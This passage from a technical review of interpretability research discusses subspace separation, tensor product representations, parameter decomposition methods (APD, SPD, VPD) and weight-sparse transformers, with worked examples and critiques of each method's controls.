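Saha and colleagues chose two functions in advance and trained the map to separate them, so training might have produced a separation in any network. An invertible map can put any two directions on separate axes unless they are exactly parallel. The closer together the directions are, the more the map has to stretch the space. The map's *condition number*, the ratio of its greatest stretch to its smallest, measures this stretching. The map for politeness and formality can have a condition number of 2. In two dimensions, a map with a condition number of 10,000 could separate directions about a hundredth of a degree apart, which are hardly separate in any useful sense. Saha and colleagues therefore limited the condition number, although it still reached about 10,000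 in some of their tests on image models.

The researchers trained the map only so that a linear readout could get the answers to task A from z_A and those to task B from z_B, and they didn't directly reward a double dissociation. However, for the 11-task networks, they started the search from neurons that already varied more on one task than the other. During training, they also kept the version of the map that produced the largest estimated drops in accuracy. These choices may have raised the scores somewhat, although the final tests used new trials.

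The best control for those networks uses tasks that should not separate. One task was to compare two stimuli, and it had two variants, one with a delay between the stimuli and one with distracting stimuli. Saha and colleagues tried to separate the basic task from each variant, using real answers and choosing the best result over all the settings they tried. The highest score was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks, so the search does not produce a dissociation for every pair of tasks.

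They ran two further controls on the motion-and-colour networks, where the learned maps scored 0.26 on average. For each learned map, they generated 100 random maps that stretched by the same amounts but in random directions, and these scored 0.001. They also trained new maps after shuffling the correct answers between trials, and these scored 0.01. The random maps show that flexibility alone isn't enough to reach the learned maps' score. The shuffled answers are a weaker control because shuffling leaves nothing for the search to find.

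Even with the controls, a map might make it possible to break one task and spare the other in a way that has little to do with how the network normally organises them. Like any ablation, removing a subspace at every time step also puts the network in states it would never otherwise reach. A dissociation between two tasks is not evidence about the other nine, and Saha and colleagues leave open whether their method extends to more than two functions at once.

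### Images and sentences

Saha and colleagues also looked for separate subspaces in pretrained image and language models. For images, they combined 800 photographs with 800 painting styles and trained a map to put content (what the picture shows) and style in different blocks. For sentences, they trained the map to separate meaning from syntax, using paraphrases as well as sentences with the same grammar but different words.

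For these models, Saha and colleagues tested only *retrieval*, although the paper's abstract describes these functions as separating under ablation. Retrieval tests whether activations with the same property are close together in the right block. The researchers found an image's nearest neighbours in the style block and counted how many had the same style, then did the same in the content block. The ratio of the two counts is 1 if the map has separated nothing. For sentences, the score is the fraction by which accuracy fell when they searched the wrong block, so 0 means no separation and 1 means complete separation.

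| Type of map | Style ratio, Swin-Base | Content ratio, Swin-Base | Syntax score, GPT-2 XL | Meaning score, GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Invertible | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Swin-Base is an image transformer. The figures for GPT-2 XL count only the nearest sentence. Most of the other image models showed the same pattern, but ResNets, a widely used family, had style ratios close to 1 even with invertible maps.

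When Saha and colleagues shuffled the content and style labels, the ratios for Swin-Base fell to about 1, so the map can't separate arbitrary groups of images. As expected, it also failed to separate the content of an image from the digit it showed, because the content determines the digit. Saha and colleagues report no such controls for the language models. The language models' result for syntax is more impressive than the one for meaning, because paraphrases often share words, while the sentences with the same grammar had few words in common.

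These results show that the information is separable, but not that the models use it separately. In comparisons with brain scans, the style block better predicted activity in early visual areas, and the content block better predicted activity in later ones. This fits what neuroscientists know about those areas but doesn't show what the image model does with either block. Saha and colleagues say the natural next step is to remove the content block and check whether the model can no longer recognise objects but can still judge textures.

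### Roles and fillers

All these tests look for parts with a fixed function, such as addition or style, but some behaviour depends on how parts combine. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding together one vector for each word, it would represent "dogs chase cats" the same way. Cognitive scientists use the term *binding problem* for the difficulty of recording which element belongs where.

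McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that networks solve it with something close to a *tensor product representation*, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, proposed in 1990. Each element, or *filler*, has a vector f, and each position, or *role*, has a vector r. The network's encoding of the whole structure is then

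E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where f ⊗ r is the matrix of all products between an entry of f and an entry of r, and W and b turn the summed matrix into an ordinary activation vector. For instance, let "cats" be (1, 0) and "dogs" (0, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" gives the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and "dogs chase cats" gives the one with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying the first matrix by the subject vector gives (1, 0), so the subject is "cats".

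To test this, McCoy and colleagues chose a set of roles, fitted the equation to a network's encodings, and gave the fitted encodings to the rest of the network in place of the real ones. The hypothesis fails for those roles if the network no longer gives the right output. Ten small recurrent networks that reversed lists of letters still got at least 99.98% of lists entirely right when the roles recorded each letter's position from both ends, but did badly when every letter had the same role.

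Schemes with more parameters didn't always do better. A scheme with 729 roles, based on the neighbouring letters, did worse than the scheme with 21 roles for position. Giving every letter the same role worked well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task where the original order doesn't matter.

McCoy and colleagues then fitted the equation to the activations at full stops in seven large language models. A separate network that they had trained to reconstruct the preceding sentence worked about as well with the fitted activations as with the real ones, and sometimes better. For complex sentences, roles based on word order fitted better than roles based on grammar. The researchers point out that the separate network's success doesn't show that the language models themselves use this structure.

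They therefore also replaced the activations inside one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, while it worked on arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. They report that its behaviour stayed largely the same, and that they could change it by editing roles. For example, in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they can move "clever" from the role of describing the subject to the role of describing the object, and the network then behaves as if the lawyer were clever.

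If networks work this way, a list of features would miss some of the structure. In the equation, "clever" has no single direction, because its contribution depends on its role. An SAE could have a latent for every combination of word and role, but the noun lists that McCoy and colleagues tested, with 300 nouns and 12 positions, would require up to 3,600 latents. The equation needs only 312 vectors, plus W and b. It also covers combinations missing from the data used to fit it, such as "scientist" as a subject, and McCoy and colleagues found that its predictions for these worked.

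The equation is also nearly decomposable, in a sense. It multiplies each filler by its role, so the effect of each depends on the other, and then adds the pairs together. The natural part to change is therefore a filler-role pair. This holds only for how the encoding is built, since later layers can make the pairs interact.

McCoy and colleagues do not claim that GPT-OSS uses the particular roles they chose. A richer set of roles can imitate a simpler one, so a good fit shows that the roles are sufficient, but not that the model distinguishes all of them. They also make no claim about how the network produces encodings of this form, which would require an account of its weights.

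## Looking for parts in the weights

Some researchers look for parts in a network's weights because the weights are the same for every prompt and, as Sharkey and colleagues pointed out, implement the network's mechanisms together with its nonlinear functions. Most of these researchers split up the weights of an ordinary network after training. A group at OpenAI instead trains networks with so few nonzero weights that a person can follow the connections.

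### Writing the weights as a sum

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced *attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD). They treat all the weights of a network as one long vector θ and write it as a sum:

θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each P is a *parameter component*, with a value for every weight in the network. Suppose a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store it might be spread over several layers, but a single component could contain them all. Removing that component should change the output when the network uses this fact and at no other time.

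There are infinitely many ways to write a vector as a sum, so APD imposes three requirements, each with its own loss term:

- *Faithfulness*: the components must add up to the original weights. The loss is the mean squared difference between θ and the sum.
- *Minimality*: a few components must be enough for any one input. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, then runs the network with only the k most influential ones. The loss is the difference between this output and the original.
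- *Simplicity*: the active components should have low *rank*. A rank-one matrix has the form uvᵀ, which means that it measures its input along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. The loss adds up the singular values of each matrix, raised to a power between 0 and 1, as an approximation to its rank.

### A network whose parts are known

Braun and colleagues tested APD on the small network from the first section, which stores five features in two dimensions as the corners of a pentagon. It computes

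x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where each of the five columns of W is one corner. Suppose only the first feature is active, at strength 1, and every entry of b is −0.35. Multiplying by W gives the first corner. Multiplying by Wᵀ then gives 1 for the first feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. After the bias and the ReLU, the output is 0.65 for the first feature and zero for the rest. If we now set every column except the first to zero, the output is exactly the same.

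The other four columns were therefore not needed for this input, and Braun and colleagues regard the five single-column matrices as the network's true parts. The loss terms favour them over the alternatives, all of which also add up to W:

| Way of dividing W | Parts that one feature needs | Total rank of those parts |
|---|---|---|
| One part, the whole matrix | 1 | 2 |
| Two parts, from singular value decomposition | Usually 2 | 2 |
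| Ten parts, one for each number | Usually 2 | 2 |
| Five parts, one for each column | 1 | 1 |

(Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix, can't produce more than two parts here because W has only two rows.)

APD recovered the directions of the five columns with an average cosine similarity of 0.998. With 40 features in ten dimensions, the similarity was 0.996. But the recovered columns were too short, at about 0.89 times the true length in the five-feature version and 0.94 times in the 40-feature version. The five-feature version was also hard to train.

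A harder test used a network that computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function, but some components also contained part of a second one. Each component is also as large as the whole network, so 100 components take up about 100 times as much memory. The results depended heavily on k, and nobody would know the right value for a real model.

### Testing the parts by random ablation

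Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the cost by dividing each weight matrix into rank-one *subcomponents*. Their method, SPD, also does without k. Small networks predict a *causal importance* g, between 0 and 1, for each subcomponent on each input. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays fully on, while one with g = 0 gets a random strength. Apart from an extra term that repeats the output test one layer at a time, the loss is

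L = (error in the sum of the weights) + β₁ × (change in the output) + β₃ × (sum of all gᵖ)

The last term pushes every importance towards zero, and the middle term pushes it back up if the output suffers.

This test is stricter than removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once. Suppose subcomponent A adds 5 to a score and subcomponent B subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5, so SPD has to count both as important.

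On the toy networks with 5 and 40 features, SPD recovered the directions of the columns almost perfectly (a similarity of 1.000) and their lengths to within about 3%. Bushnaq and colleagues also inserted an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, into the middle of the five-feature network. SPD had 20 subcomponents available to represent this matrix and used two, the fewest that can add up to a two-dimensional identity matrix. By contrast, a transcoder could keep lowering its loss on such a layer by adding narrower latents.

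The two subcomponents aren't unique, however. Any two perpendicular directions of length 1, u and w, satisfy uuᵀ + wwᵀ = I, so another run could find a different pair. Bushnaq and colleagues found subcomponents in a larger matrix that also had no preferred set of directions. They argue that this doesn't matter because the subcomponents always act together and belong to one component. Similarly, Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs reliably recovered a plane but divided it differently each time.

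APD and SPD also give different results for the network with 100 functions. In the matrix that carries the neurons' results back to the residual stream, APD found about 100 parts, one for each function, while SPD found a single part of rank 50. The researchers did not know beforehand which was right, so this matrix can't serve as a test with a known answer. They favour SPD's result because it matches the network's computation more closely, and they attribute APD's to a bad choice of k.

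But SPD's result also depends on a setting, the strength of its importance penalty. When Bushnaq and colleagues made the penalty too strong, SPD also split this matrix into roughly one piece per function. The reconstruction got worse, which would have warned a researcher who didn't know the correct answer. When the penalty was too weak, each function used many subcomponents. Results for versions of the network with two or three layers also varied with the random seed.

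### From toy networks to language models

In April 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a third method, VPD, to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 28 million of these lie outside the token embeddings, which the researchers didn't decompose. The V stands for "adversarial", because VPD also searches for the combination of ablations that does the most damage. Its loss has five terms:

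- the change in the output under the worst ablations it can find
- the change in the output under random ablations
- the importance penalty from SPD
- a penalty on subcomponents that are important at many positions
- the size of whatever the subcomponents leave out of the original weights

VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available, of which about 10,000 ended up with a noticeable role. On average, 205 were important at each token position. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different subcomponents switched on. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model predicted equally well.

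| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones fully, the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with any importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The sum of the parts is therefore close to the original, but the short description for each input loses a lot. Bushnaq and colleagues note that an earlier SAE recovered 10% when it replaced just one layer of GPT-4, although the models are too different for a close comparison. VPD also gave a better trade-off than transcoders between accuracy and the number of active parts when each method used its normal training objective. This advantage disappeared when the researchers matched the objectives, but VPD degraded less when they tested it under conditions it was not trained for.

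VPD's clearest contribution was to find a part responsible for an attention behaviour that didn't coincide with a head. One head in the model's second attention layer mostly attends to the previous token, and a researcher might have named it the "previous token head". VPD instead found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that together favour recent tokens in several heads. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating other subcomponents in the same matrix had little effect.

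The researchers also tested whether they could change one part without disturbing the rest. They edited a subcomponent that is important for completing emoticons so that the model would put an "o" after the colon. The edit worked, but fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better trade-off between the intended change and side effects. The researchers describe the example as cherry-picked. *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project with the same model, improved fine-tuning by restricting it to a single subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. Both results suggest that the parts are useful for changing the model's behaviour, but neither systematically tests whether the parts are independent.

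Even so, *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, a forum post announcing VPD, calls the approach more or less ready for models people care about. The largest model so far is Qwen-3-8B, with about eight billion parameters, on which *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) demonstrated another method. This method decomposes activations and weights together, and ties each piece of the weights to the activation features that it reads or writes. It trains on reconstruction at the weight matrix under study, which helps it scale. VPD's objective depends on the final output instead, so VPD checks more directly whether later layers use what a part produces.

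### Whether the penalties create the parts

A method that rewards sparse, simple parts might produce them from a network that has none. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every training example gets its own component. Suppose a network only multiplies its input by 3. One could write this weight as 3 + 3 − 3 and say that the first piece handles one input, the second handles another, and the third is never important. The first two pieces each give the right answer on their own input, and all three add up to the original weight, but they don't correspond to separate parts of the network.

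Random ablation exposes a lookup table of this kind. Unimportant parts have to be harmless at any strength and in any combination, but if the second piece stays on while the network processes the first input, the network multiplies by 6 instead of 3. This test is the researchers' best reply to the objection that their penalties create the parts. Ordinary SAEs and transcoders have no equivalent safeguard.

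The reply is incomplete because one of VPD's penalties directly rewards splitting. If a subcomponent is fully important at 1,000 positions in a batch, its frequency penalty is proportional to 1,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 9,970. If two subcomponents each cover 500 of those positions instead, their combined penalty is proportional to 2 × 500 × log₂(501), or about 8,970. Bushnaq and colleagues added the penalty because some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs. They say they aren't confident it is the best choice, and that nobody has a general measure of how simple a piece of computation is.

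To test for splitting, they trained VPD with four different numbers of available subcomponents, the largest eight times the smallest. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time, whereas transcoders with larger dictionaries used more latents. This is good evidence that VPD doesn't split parts merely because it has room. But they didn't vary the strength of the penalties, which had changed the number of parts in SPD. The similar counts also don't show that the runs found the same parts. Cao and colleagues call decompositions of the weights "nonunique" unless something else constrains them, and use the model's activations as the constraint. If those activation features varied between runs, as SAE latents do, the pieces of the weights could vary too.

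The safeguard also works only to the extent that removing the parts really is harmless. After 20 steps of searching for damaging ablations, the altered model's predictions differed from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.83. The divergence rose to 25.3 after 160 steps and 40.2 after 320. By the usual form of this measure, a model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore ruins the output.

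Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this and want better robustness, but don't think it should be total. A network with many overlapping parts contains a little interference from each, and an adversary can add up these small effects until they change the output. A description that ignored them would still be accurate in nearly every case that matters. They propose requiring robustness to the ablations researchers would realistically perform, and admit they don't know how much robustness is needed to combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model.

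Decomposing the weights doesn't remove the need for inputs either. VPD uses the model's activations to predict which subcomponents are important, and researchers label each subcomponent by reading text on which it is important. Its measure of how strongly a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent interact comes almost entirely from the weights, but data is still needed to determine whether the interaction raises or lowers attention. What counts as unimportant also depends on the training text. If some weights matter only when a prompt contains a secret phrase that never occurs in that text, removing them would appear harmless.

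### Training a network with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) avoided decomposition by training transformers on Python code with most of their weights set to zero. They began with a dense network, in which nearly all weights are nonzero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which made the network less likely to spread a concept over many entries.

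They wrote 20 tasks in which the network has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find a circuit, they trained a mask that keeps or removes each *node*, meaning a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They mean-ablated the removed nodes and looked for the smallest circuit that still did the task well enough. They also ran the reverse test, and removing only the circuit from the full network severely damaged performance.

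The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron becomes positive at any opening quotation mark, and a second becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. If the signal there is negative, the network predicts a single mark. The components that do this have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they aren't isolated, but a person could inspect every connection.

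Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a failure. The network closes a list with two brackets instead of one if an "open bracket" signal, averaged over all the tokens so far, is high enough. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05. The network should therefore close a long enough nested list with only one bracket, and the full network did make this mistake on long lists. This would have been hard to guess from its good performance on short ones.

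At the same level of ability, the circuits in sparse networks had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense networks. Part of this difference comes from the counting method. Gao and colleagues remove nodes, then count every nonzero weight between those that remain. In a dense network, nearly all of these weights are nonzero, so even connections with a negligible effect add to the total. Circuit size is also only a stand-in for how well people can understand a circuit. Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose them because they looked simple. Even so, the bracket circuit involved parts with about 1,500 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could have traced it without examples of the task.

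Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense ones of similar ability. Making a network of a given size sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger networks improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep their networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

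### Whether ordinary networks work the same way

Clean circuits in sparse networks show that a transformer can do some tasks with a few understandable parts, but a dense network may do the same tasks differently, since the sparse training rule removed most of the alternatives. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually in sparse networks, but not in dense ones. Dense networks could still have simple parts, each made of many weights, as in parameter decomposition.

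Gao and colleagues offer some evidence of a connection between sparse and dense networks. Dense networks of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, and both kinds mostly had trouble predicting the same tokens. But two networks can make the same mistakes for different reasons, and these had learned from the same kind of data, which could explain the similarity.

They answer more directly by training a sparse network together with *bridges*, which translate activations between it and an existing dense network. The training requires the combined system to keep working when its layers come from both networks. In one test, the researchers changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense network, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test with the ends of lines of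 code had a weaker effect.

These tests show that part of the sparse network can be used to find a direction that controls the dense one, but not that the dense network computes the signal by the same steps. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary and point out that each bridge is a kind of SAE whose latents are the sparse network's activations, so it could have the same problems as other SAEs. For the most capable models, they suggest training a bridged sparse network only on a narrow range of text, such as examples of deception or refusal. This would take far fewer resources than explaining the whole model, but the match between the two networks could fail on text outside that range.
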